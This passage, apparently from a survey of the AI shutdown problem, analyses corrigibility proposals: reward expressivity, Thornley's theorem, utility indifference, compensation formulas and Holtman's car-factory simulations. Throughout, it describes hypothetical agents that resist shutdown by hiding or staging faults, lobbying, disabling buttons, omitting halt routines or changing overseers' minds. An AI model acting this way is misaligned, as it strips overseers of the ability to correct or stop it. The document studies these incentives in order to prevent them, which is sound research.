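Designers can solve the problem by making the state in each window record whether the agent accepted last time, so that they can permit one action in each case. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for constructing states removes one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the states but, instead of maximising a single reward, lets the designer use several, each with a minimum that an acceptable policy must reach. With γ = 0.9, an agent that accepts every update has a discounted count of 10 acceptances, one that accepts none has 0, and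 one that accepts in a single window has about 5. Requiring a count of at least 2 and at most 8 (the second limit is a minimum on the negative of the count) leaves only the acceptable policies. Miura proves that some set of rewards and minimums will separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy matches an unacceptable one in how often it takes each action in each state.

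That proviso matters for corrigibility. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so no reward can give one a higher value than the other from the start. The same is true of two agents that act so that they never receive a shutdown request and differ only in whether they would comply with one.

Abel and colleagues provide an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists in a single known environment. The test computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for a reward that gives the acceptable policies equal value and these neighbouring policies less, by as wide a margin as possible. If the widest margin is zero, no suitable reward exists. They ran the test on random sets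 of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

An agent's preferences over histories can be VNM-coherent even if no Markov reward represents them. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), preferences over policies correspond to a Markov reward only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. So corrigible behaviour that no Markov reward produces may still be coherent.

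### Rewards for what humans could have done

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward is suitable in all of them. Suppose a robot's shortest route requires cutting a cable. In one building the cable belongs to a disused lamp, and in another it connects the shutdown button. If the reward depends only on the robot's position and action, cutting the cable earns the same reward in both buildings, but the designers want the robot to do it only in the first. They could add the button's condition to the state, but they ultimately care whether people could still stop the robot if they tried, which depends on everything in the building that might get in their way.

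Skalse and Abate call tasks like this *modal* because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. For example, an agent may be told that it should always be able to return to its starting point, and it can obey without ever going back. They define a modal reward as one that may depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action. An ordinary reward can replace a modal reward in any one environment, but no single ordinary reward can replace it in every environment unless the modal reward's dependence on the transitions makes no difference.

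A commenter on TurnTrout's post had come to a similar view of corrigibility. The commenter thought utilities over histories of actions were too broad, because they can favour any arbitrary string of actions, but also too narrow, because "humans have control over the AI" is a statement about what would happen if the humans acted differently, and a history records only what did happen.

Attainable utility preservation, the penalty that interested TurnTrout, is modal in this sense because it depends on what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing. Suppose that by default the humans would send the agent to A and leave it stuck there. An agent that disables the mechanism and walks to A can still move to B and C, so its abilities differ from the default and it is penalised. If the humans would have chosen C, the same formula penalises the agent for not being stuck at C. TurnTrout found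 that this sometimes makes an agent accept shutdown without making it seek shutdown in general. However, this happens only in a narrow range of situations, mainly those where the agent is shut down immediately if it does nothing, and he did not regard the penalty as a solution.

Skalse and Abate sketch a method for learning many modal tasks. The agent keeps separate estimates of how well it could do at various side tasks, and its reward depends on those estimates. The method arguably doesn't cover the instruction closest to corrigibility, which is never to enter a state where the agent would be unable to receive a feedback signal. They concede this in a footnote, adding that the instruction makes sense only when there is a second party to send the signal.

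### Thornley's theorem

All the obstacles so far concern rewards. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks instead what follows from an agent's preferences after training, whatever produced them. Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers a situation in which the agent has three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. The choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. Thornley then assumes six things about the agent:

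- *Option Set Independence.* Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction.* It predicts what it would do at the next step and judges its present options accordingly.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* It is indifferent between two histories that differ only in which of the three options it took.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other inside a larger lottery.
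- *Transitivity.* This is the same condition as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of that name.
- *Better Chances.* It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

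To outline the proof, suppose the button is pressed with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. By the third and fourth assumptions, continuing to run after trying to prevent a press is exactly as good for the agent as continuing to run after leaving the button alone, and the same holds for being shut down. The three options are therefore mixtures of the same two prospects. By Better Chances, the agent prefers the mixture that gives the highest probability to whichever prospect it prefers. The proof doesn't require the agent to have a utility function, so the result covers more agents than the calculations of Soares and colleagues did.

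The third assumption allows the agent to care whether the button gets pressed, but not whether it tried to interfere, so it excludes caring about tampering for its own sake. The reward for taking the right action and TurnTrout's prohibition both violate this assumption, because they assign different values to histories that differ only in the forbidden step. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if a designer can specify such a utility function and be sure that the agent has it.

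Thornley doubts that anyone can be sure of this. Suppose engineers lower an agent's reward during training whenever it blocks someone's way to the button, until it stops doing so. The agent may have learned a general aversion to tampering, or only an aversion to blocking people's way. In the second case, it might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Engineers could train against each of these behaviours separately without ever learning which aversion the agent had. The aversion might also be too weak to withstand a temptation much larger than any the agent met in training. Soares and colleagues saw the same gap in penalties written by programmers, but here it lies in what the agent learned.

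Two further theorems explain why the temptation to influence the button might be common and large. One assumes that the agent can compare every pair of options, an assumption that Thornley tries to drop in later work. For example, an agent might look for facts and prefer more facts to fewer, with between 0 and 5 to find in a short run and between 0 and 5 in a long one. There are 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the others it prefers one length to the other, so it has something to gain from influencing the button.

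The other concerns patience. If the agent would give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step, and is indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after an empty step, then it will also give up 50 facts now to postpone a shutdown and find 101. So losing facts won't reliably deter the agent from interfering, and a more patient agent will give up more of them to do so.

### What a request changes

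In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it applies to the case people worry about. For example, Thorstad's dog picks something up on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it than not, but given that someone has told him to drop it, he would rather drop it. Thornley's agent has only the preference it has without a request, because in Thornley's model nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may make that request.

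The request changes the agent's beliefs by giving it evidence that continuing may end badly, and a strongly worded request is stronger evidence. Suppose a normal run is worth 10 to the agent, a catastrophe −100 and shutdown 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, continuing is worth 8.9. If the request raises that chance to 20%, continuing is worth −12, and the agent prefers to shut down. All six of Thornley's assumptions can still hold. In such a case the theorem implies that the agent will try to get the shutdown button pressed, which Thorstad doesn't mind.

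A request also changes the history. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may be indifferent between preventing and causing a button press when nobody has asked for anything, but once someone has asked, one of those actions is disobedient. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, even though no engineer had to train it specifically to leave buttons alone. Thorstad argues that such training is needed only if one has already assumed that the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

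Both effects depend on what the agent values. If it doesn't care whether humans suffer a catastrophe, the run is worth 10 to it both before and after the request, however well it understands the warning. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of the shutdown problem could reply that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. But Thorstad says they would have to argue for this, and that the difficulty of making an agent do *everything* people want doesn't establish it, because an agent can sometimes disobey people, as Thorstad's dog does, without being willing to kill them.

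Thornley and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. Thornley wants assurance that an agent won't tamper, and an unverifiable aversion to tampering doesn't provide it, even if the agent probably has one. Thorstad wants to know whether the theorem shows that a dangerous agent would be difficult to shut down, which takes more than an unverified possibility of tampering. The theorem would support a prediction of catastrophe only if trained agents cared so little about human wishes that an emphatic warning left their preferences unchanged.

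Thorstad's reply can reassure a designer only if the agent's concern for human wishes outweighs its other goals and also covers what it does before anyone asks. Thorstad's model begins with the human's move, so the agent cannot influence whether a request comes. Suppose it could, and it valued never being asked at 10, being asked and obeying at 5, and being asked and refusing at 0. It would obey any request it received, but it would also try to prevent requests from being made.

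## Setting the shutdown payoff so that neither outcome is worth forcing

An agent that values a run without shutdown requests at 10, and a run in which it obeys one at 5, will try to prevent requests. The obvious fix is to raise the 5 to 10. Thornley's theorem supports this approach. It implies that an agent that doesn't mind tampering in itself can be trusted not to tamper with the shutdown button only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. The simplest way to have no preference is to be indifferent, valuing both outcomes equally.

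### A fixed payoff

Soares and colleagues first join the programmers' two utility functions in the simplest way. The combined function U equals the normal function U_N if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function U_S if someone does. U_S equals *c* if the agent then shuts down and less than *c* if it refuses.

The choice of *c* determines how a press compares with a normal run. The first two theorems concern an agent that can give up some reward to change the chance of a press. It will do so to make a press less likely if *c* is low enough (Theorem 1), and to make one more likely if *c* is high enough (Theorem 2).

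The proofs also show where the limits lie. Let *q* be the chance of no press if the agent leaves the button alone. Manipulation shifts that chance by δ and lowers the value of a normal run by χ, to *v*. Leaving the button alone is then worth

q(v + χ) + (1 − q)c

and an action that makes a press less likely is worth

(q + δ)v + (1 − q − δ)c

The second exceeds the first when δ(v − c) is greater than qχ, which means that prevention pays when

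c < v − qχ/δ

The same steps for an action that makes a press more likely show that causing one pays when

c > v + qχ/δ

In the earlier example, a normal run was worth 10, manipulation reduced that to 9, and the chance of a press was 0.5 by default, 0.1 after hiding a fault and 0.9 after staging one. So *q* is 0.5, *v* is 9, χ is 1 and δ is 0.4. The fraction is then 1.25, which gives the limits of 7.75 and 10.25 stated there. The fraction is proportional to χ, which is why the range was narrower when manipulation reduced the reward by less.

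Soares and colleagues recommend setting *c* to the most utility available without a press, here 10. This is much nearer the upper limit than the lower one, because manipulation reduces the value of a normal run but not of shutdown. An agent that hides a fault usually goes on to a normal run and takes the loss, while an agent that stages a fault is usually shut down and avoids it. If the agent could guarantee a press, it would always avoid the loss, and the upper limit would be exactly 10 however much effort the trick took. A designer who is unsure of the right number therefore has more room for error below 10 than above it.

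The theorems don't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. An agent might put extra effort into making sure that a new subagent accepts correction, which might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. Soares and colleagues point out that this action has the same form as hiding a fault, since both take effort and lower the chance of a press.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) found the same narrow balance by simulating an agent that runs a car factory, which can build ten cars per step. Each petrol car earns the agent a reward of 2 and each electric car 1, until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, each petrol car earns it −2. Without lobbying, people press the button after the sixth step. The agent can give up one car in any step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven rewards for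 electric cars built after the press. At 1.5 and below the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 and above it lobbied for an earlier one. It did no lobbying only when the reward was 2, the same as petrol cars had earned before the press.

As Holtman notes, designers would have to find this number before they start the agent. If people chose it when the button was pressed, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about it. The right number also changes. Suppose the agent in the example finds a better method and a normal run becomes worth 15. The safe range rises to 12.75 to 15.25, and a payoff of 10, which used to be exactly right, now gives the agent a reason to hide faults.

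### Armstrong's detonator

Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, had already worked out how to balance the payoffs without knowing how much utility the AI would otherwise get. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* calls his idea the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. In his own *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI would take control of the detonator first, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up as much as carrying out its plan. Designers who knew how much utility the AI would get from its plan, however, could simply lower that utility and wouldn't need the detonator.

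Armstrong's solution is to calculate the payoff from the AI's own utility function, whatever that function contains. A chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the signal from the detonator gets through. Armstrong groups the possible worlds that have the same history up to that event, so each group contains some worlds where the signal gets through and others where it fails. The AI's utility stays the same in the worlds where the signal fails. In each world where the signal gets through, the designers subtract the average utility of all such worlds in the group and add the average utility of the group's worlds where the signal fails.

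For example, suppose the worlds where the signal fails have an average utility of 10, and there are two equally likely worlds where it gets through, with utilities of 0 and 4. Their average is 2, so the designers add 8 to each, making them 8 and 12. The AI still prefers the second world to the first by 4 points. But it now expects 10 whether or not the signal gets through, so it has nothing to gain by changing the odds. Armstrong proves that its decisions before the event are the same whatever the odds, so the designers can make it almost certain that the signal gets through.

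The designers can't make the signal completely certain to get through, because the average over worlds where it fails would then be zero divided by zero. Armstrong therefore preferred a quantum measurement, because the AI can't find out in advance that the signal is sure to get through.

A designer might instead try to convince the AI that nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong (2015) argues against this in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, because that belief is hard to define in basic terms and because giving a false belief to a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. Indifference changes what the AI values and leaves its beliefs accurate. The designers have to adjust the payoff in worlds where the signal gets through to match the payoff in worlds where it doesn't. The reverse adjustment would make the AI act as though shutdown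 always worked.

### The compensation formula

Soares and colleagues adapted this idea to an agent that acts once before the button and once after it. They also let U_S be any function that rewards shutdown, including one that depends on the first action, such as whether the agent built a machine that won't stop when told to. If the first action is *a*, the combined utility is

- U_N if nobody presses the button
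- U_S + f(a) if someone does

where the compensation f(a) is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E is the expected value, given the condition after the vertical bar and that the agent has done *a*. The first term makes up for the normal run the agent loses, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one.

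One can calculate f without circularity, even though it depends on what the agent would do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. By the time the agent chooses its second action, it has already taken the first, so f(a) is a fixed number. Adding the same number to the utilities of shutting down and refusing can't change which is higher. So one can find the best response to a press from U_S alone, and the best action without a press from U_N alone. These give f(a) for each possible first action, and the agent can then choose among the first actions.

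This argument also proves Theorem 3, which says that after a press the agent acts exactly as if it were maximising U_S.

Theorem 4 says that the agent won't accept any loss on its normal goal, however small, to change the chance of a press. Write v(a) for E[U_N | no press; a]. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects v(a). If someone does, it expects the value of U_S plus f(a), and since f(a) subtracts the expected value of U_S and adds v(a), it again expects v(a). The chance of a press then makes no difference:

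E[U; a] = P(no press) × v(a) + P(press) × v(a) = v(a)

The agent chooses the first action with the highest v(a), so if manipulating costs it anything at all, it prefers not to.

Theorem 5 follows from the same equation. A maximiser of U_N that was certain nobody would press the button would also choose its first action by v(a), so the indifferent agent makes the same choice. If no press comes, the second action is the same too, because U is then simply U_N. (Acting this way causes trouble when the agent can link a press to bad luck, and it gives the agent no reason to make its successors obey the button.)

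We can recompute the example with shutdown worth 20 and refusal worth 0. When the payoff was fixed at 20, staging a fault was the best action.

| First action | Chance of a press | Value of a normal run | Compensation | Value of shutting down | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hide a fault | 0.1 | 9 | −11 | 9 | 9 |
| Stage a fault | 0.9 | 9 | −11 | 9 | 9 |

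After an honest first action and a press, shutting down is worth 20 − 10 = 10 and refusing is worth 0 − 10 = −10, so the agent shuts down. If the designer had set shutdown at 0 and refusal at −20, the compensation would be 10, 9 and 9, and the last two columns would be the same.

Compensation works better than even a perfectly chosen fixed payoff. With *c* fixed at 10, hiding a fault was worth 9.1 and staging one was worth 9.9, because an agent that ended up shut down did not lose anything for its trick. With compensation, the value of shutting down falls along with the value of the normal run, so the agent loses the full 1 either way. Compensation also adjusts when the value of a normal run changes. If a normal run becomes worth 15, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and both tricks are worth 14.

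As in Armstrong's version, there must always be some chance that nobody presses the button. If staging a fault made a press certain, v would be undefined for that action and the formula would not apply.

### Compensation over many steps

Agents usually act more than twice, and their prospects change as they go. Soares and colleagues note that the compensation then needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) express the compensation as a single "corrective reward", which the agent receives just after its goal changes. This reward equals what the agent could have expected from then on under the old reward, minus what it expects under the new one. They prove that an agent compensated this way maximises the old reward until the change and the new reward afterwards.

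In their example, a robot at a concert venue first decides who gets an over-18 wristband and later sells drinks to the people wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can correctly judge from appearance whether a visitor is an adult two times out of three. Staff check one visitor in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake they find. It gains 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband.

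If the robot adds up the two rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because each wristband leads to a sale later. It expects 0.99 per visitor this way, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance. A corrective reward between the two jobs cancels the expected income from the bar. That leaves only the penalties at the door, which are 0.005 per visitor if everyone gets a wristband and 0.0033 if the robot goes by appearance. So the robot goes by appearance, and it still serves anyone with a wristband later.

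Holtman also added compensation to the agent in the car factory. Without it, an agent that could delay the button press by two steps each time it lobbied postponed it for the whole 25-step run. With compensation, the agent never lobbied at any of the five levels of lobbying power tested, and the press always came after the sixth step.

It also matters when the agent estimates its loss. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from that point if it had carried on. This may give it a reason to avoid places where it can be shut down. Suppose the agent's work takes it past the button half the time, and someone shuts it down whenever it gets there. Carrying on from the button would have been worth only 7, because that route is a detour, while a run that never passes the button is worth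 10. The naive compensation is 7, so the agent expects 8.5 on average. If it can plan a way round the button that lowers its reward by 1, it expects 9, so it goes round. The paper's alternative is to give the agent what it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown, which is 10. The agent then expects 10 if it does nothing special about the button and 9 if it goes round.

### What indifference assumes about the human

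Theorem 4 shows that the agent won't pay to influence the human, but it doesn't follow that the human will ask for a shutdown when one is needed. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out conditions under which compensation is enough. Their running example is a chatbot that tries to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. They assume that:

- if the agent takes whatever first action is best for its normal goal, given that no shutdown request comes, the human still requests shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for them than stopping;
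- after any such action, the agent can still obey, and so can anything it has built;
- every instruction remains possible, whatever the agent does;
- shutdown never leaves the human worse off than some neutral level.

Under these conditions, compensation and a large enough penalty for refusing to shut down make the agent obey. This guarantee covers only the requests the human actually makes, not how the agent would respond to a request in circumstances that never arise.

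Carey and Everitt regard the first two conditions together as the main assumption. The first is demanding, as the chatbot example shows. With compensation, the chatbot has no incentive to talk people out of switching it off. But it still has an incentive to be absorbing, because that is its normal goal, and someone absorbed in a conversation may not notice that it is time to end it.

### Three colours

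A commenter on TurnTrout's post proposed adding black states to the environment, for an agent that has neither disabled the correction mechanism nor been corrected. The commenter used Holtman's compensation to balance these against the blue (corrected) states.

In the black states, let A be worth 3, C worth 2 and B worth 1, as before. Suppose a correction gives the agent a new goal on which C is worth 5 and the other places are worth nothing. A corrected agent then goes to C, as the humans want. The compensation is the most the agent could have earned under the old goal without a correction, minus the most it can earn under the new goal after one, which is 3 − 5 = −2. The corrected agent therefore ends up with 5 − 2 = 3. The red states, which the agent reaches by disabling the mechanism, must all be worth less than the worst black state, so let them be worth 0.

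| | Humans intend to correct the agent | Humans intend to leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't interfere | corrected: 3 | uncorrected: 3 |
| The agent talks them into the opposite | uncorrected: 3 | corrected: 3 |
| The agent disables the mechanism | 0 | 0 |

This agent technically meets TurnTrout's definition of strict corrigibility, because disabling is never optimal. But the low value of the red states is what makes it so, and that is a penalty on one named action, much like the "hacky prohibition". The compensation only makes the first two rows equal, and TurnTrout wrote that such a tie "wouldn't fit the spirit of strict corrigibility". If manipulation counts as well as sabotage, the agent is only weakly corrigible, because one of its optimal policies leaves the humans alone but others manipulate them.

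Making either black or blue worth more brings back one of the two kinds of manipulation. When they are worth the same, the agent prefers honesty only if manipulation would make it do worse at its normal goal, which depends on the environment and not on the compensation.

Holtman tested this in the simulated car factory by letting the agent itself press or disable the button in the third step. Either action multiplied the number of cars the agent built in that step by some factor. At a factor of 0.99, the agent left the button alone. At 1.00, pressing it, disabling it and leaving it alone were equally good. At 1.01, the agent pressed or disabled it.

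Holtman thinks that designers can usually keep the factor below 1 fairly easily, by building the agent and the button so that interfering takes substantial physical resources. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* is less optimistic, because the agent might find another use for the button's materials or computing power and gain slightly by removing it. For a physical button, Holtman's answer seems good enough, since designers can choose one that is hard to reach and worth little as scrap. The answer is less convincing when shutdown depends on a person's decision, because the agent may be able to change that person's mind with a single sentence, which may take no extra resources if its job is to talk to people.

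Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that the agent would also be indifferent to keeping the compensation, because deleting its corrective reward would not change its expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent has a small incentive to keep the compensation. Their agent changes goals at a fixed time. If a button determines when the goal changes, the same adjustment can give the agent a small incentive to get the button pressed. If shutdown is worth 20 and the amount subtracted is reduced by 1%, the agent expects 0.2 more after a press than without one. It would then stage a fault whenever doing so meant giving up less than 0.08 in reward. Setting shutdown at 0 and refusal below 0 would remove this incentive, but an agent that expected to obey would again be indifferent to keeping the compensation.

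## Checking an indifferent agent for side effects, and the proposed repairs

The compensation formula makes an agent rank its first actions solely by the value it expects if nobody presses the button, so anything that matters only after a press doesn't affect the ranking. Soares and colleagues proved this and then looked for harm it could cause.

### Machines that don't stop

In their example, an agent about to start a construction project has to write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can include a routine that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button. Suppose writing the routine lowers the value of a normal run from 10 to 9.99, and the shutdown function assigns 0 to a shutdown in which all the machines stop and −1,000 to one in which they keep running.

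| | With the routine | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a normal run | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown function after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent leaves the routine out and gains 0.01 by doing so, even if someone presses the button. The compensation subtracts the agent's expected value of the shutdown function, so an expected −1,000 becomes a bonus of 1,000. If the designers raise the penalty to a million, the bonus also rises to a million.

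In general (Theorem 6), if one first action is better than another by ε for the normal goal but worse by δ for the shutdown function, the agent prefers it, however small ε is and however large δ is. This follows directly from Theorem 4, by which the expected utility of any first action *a* is v(a), its value for the normal goal if nobody presses the button. The two actions therefore differ in expected utility by ε, and δ doesn't appear. The same holds when the agent rewrites its own code or starts new processes, so it won't accept even the slightest loss on its normal goal to keep its shutdown behaviour working.

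Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix, because two of their five requirements conflict. If the agent must act exactly like a maximiser of the normal goal until someone presses the button, it has to leave the routine out, since that maximiser would. To make it include the routine, the designers have to decide how much of the normal goal it should give up for machines that stop. If it were willing to give up any amount, it might spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

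### Pressing the button after bad luck

The next example is a coin toss. The normal goal is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Assume that nobody else is going to press it. The agent compares the two by their value given no press:

Watch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

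Build the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

Once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives compensation for the normal run it has lost. The formula values that run at 10 because it averages only over runs in which the button wasn't pressed, and in all of those the coin landed heads.

The arm would be worth 10 whatever the odds of heads, even one in a million. An agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to doing damage whenever its luck is bad, so that people press the button for it. An agent can also have a reason to prevent a press. If a device presses the button on heads, the formula gives a value of 0, and the agent gains 5 by removing the device. Similarly, if a group of people would shut the agent down on hearing of something it regards as a great success, the agent has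 a reason to change those people.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending that people manage the news. The arm makes an unpressed button evidence that the coin landed heads, but doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but leave the details to others.

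The obvious counterfactual is what the agent would get if an outside intervention kept the button unpressed, written do(no press) in causal notation. This intervention does not affect the coin, so a normal run is worth 5 with or without the arm.

However, if the designers make the substitution only in the first term of the compensation, the agent still gains from using the arm. On heads it has a normal run worth 10, and on tails it gets compensation worth 5, for an average of 7.5. One remedy is to calculate the compensation after the coin has landed. A normal run is then worth 0 on tails, so the average falls to 5.

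Another remedy drops the compensation altogether. In causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

where U_N is the normal function and U_S the shutdown function. Both terms concern a button that someone else has set, so the agent gets no credit for changing the chance of a press. Watching and building the arm come out equal, and any effort that goes into the arm makes it worse. The heavy machinery comes out right as well. With the routine the agent scores 9.99 + 0, and without it 10 − 1,000, so a penalty in the shutdown function now has the effect its designers intended.

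### Betting on the button

Suppose the agent's normal goal is to have as many paperclips as possible a year from now, and someone offers it a bet on the button. The agent wins one paperclip if nobody presses the button, but a million paperclips are destroyed if someone does. The bet stays in a sealed container until long after the button no longer matters, so it can't affect anybody's decision. An agent with the compensation formula accepts the bet because it counts only what happens if nobody presses the button. It accepts even if the chance of a press is 99%, in which case the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average.

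This example comes from the LessWrong post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which traces the bad bet to a conflict between two conditions:

- *Sane pure bets.* If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference.* If one action has a higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

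The second condition forbids an agent from choosing an action that is worse for it whether or not the event happens, just to change the event's probability.

The proof uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one of them will win. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but it can bet on the result by sending a courier to one of the countries. The courier usually persuades the king he visits to surrender, so the country he visits wins with probability 0.1. He also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

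| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, the sensible bet is on Southland, which is worth 0.8 instead of 0.1. But a bet on Southland pays 0.1 more, whoever wins, if the courier takes it to Southland, so by weak indifference the agent prefers to send it there. If the courier is going to Southland, the sensible bet is on Northland. But a bet on Northland pays 0.1 more, whoever wins, if the courier takes it to Northland. The agent therefore prefers to bet on Northland and send the bet there, which is the option it first rejected, so its preferences are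 circular.

One can construct four options like these for any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally. So no general method can produce agents that always satisfy both conditions without circular preferences, though a particular agent may never face such a choice.

An agent using the compensation formula satisfies weak indifference but turns down favourable bets. So does an agent using causal indifference, to a lesser degree, because it gives the two forced cases fixed weights instead of their real probabilities. Suppose both utility functions count paperclips, and a bet wins 2 if nobody presses the button and loses 3 if someone does. With a 1% chance of a press, the bet is worth 1.95 on average, but the causal indifference agent scores it as 2 − 3 = −1 and turns it down.

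One commenter on the post would rather give up sane pure bets. In their example, an AI tasked with making people more intelligent can either do careful studies or release a virus that works sooner and also rewrites people's values so that they never want to shut the AI down. If the chance of a press is close to zero either way, the condition favours the virus. The objection seems right, since the condition doesn't depend on why a press is unlikely. But the commenter's alternative, a weighted sum over the two forced cases much like Taylor's, wouldn't by itself rule out the virus. The virus still does better when the button is forced to stay unpressed, so the agent will avoid it only if the shutdown function penalises it heavily enough.

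### Acting as if a press were impossible

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat this strange betting as a tool, which they call effective disbelief. Their Theorem 13 compares two agents. One maximises a reward R while acting as if some event Z could never happen. The other has accurate beliefs, but its reward is a constant *c* whenever Z happens and R otherwise. The two behave identically if Z is *unriggable*, meaning that no policy changes its probability.

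Suppose Z has a probability of 0.9, and two plans are worth 10 and 6 if Z doesn't happen. With *c* at 100, the second agent values the plans at 90 + 1 = 91 and 90 + 0.6 = 90.6. It multiplies both original values by 0.1 and adds 90, so it ranks the plans just as an agent that believed Z wouldn't happen would. Now suppose the worse plan raises the probability of Z to 0.95. Its value becomes 95 + 0.3 = 95.3, and the agent switches to that plan because it makes Z more likely. So the designers need an event that the agent can't influence, such as the quantum measurement in Armstrong's detonator example, rather than a button that people press when they are worried.

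An agent of this kind also has no reason to build machines that stop, because it gets *c* after Z whatever state the world is in. (Soares and colleagues say that a later version of Armstrong's method avoids the problem with successors, but that its agents still take bad gambles.)

Armstrong and O'Rourke replace an event the agent can influence with one it can't. Their robot at the concert venue was handing out wristbands so that it could sell more drinks later. In one version of the repair, the reward for selling a drink depends on whether the visitor *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. The robot can't change this, so it goes back to serving only people it believes to be adults. With a shutdown button, however, the agent would obey the decision people would have made in some hypothetical situation, regardless of what they actually decide.

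A second version, the causal counterfactual, is meant to leave people in control. The drinks reward now counts only for the one visitor in a hundred whom staff check. A drink earns 1 if that visitor is an adult and loses 1 otherwise. Two-thirds of the visitors who look like adults are adults, so serving one of them is worth 0.01 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/300 on average, and serving someone who looks too young is worth −1/300. Wristbands don't affect either number, because the robot controls neither who gets checked nor how old they are. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, once the agent can no longer affect whether the original event has happened, it maximises whichever reward corresponds to the event's outcome. To use this for shutdown, designers have to find some part of the human decision that the agent can't influence, and it is not obvious that one exists if the agent talks to the people who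 decide.

### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman calculates the compensation when the button is pressed, using the actual state of the world at that moment. It is still the normal reward lost minus the shutdown reward gained. In the simulated car factory, the agent could take a gamble that produced 20 cars or none, and an arm pressed the button if the gamble failed. The compensation was therefore calculated after the outcome was known. An agent with a version of the earlier formula gambled at every probability of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. Holtman's agent refused at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled at 0.6 and 0.7, so it judged the gamble on its odds and ignored the arm. Holtman still counts this as a failure at 0.5 and above, because the agent is willing to set up a press of its own button.

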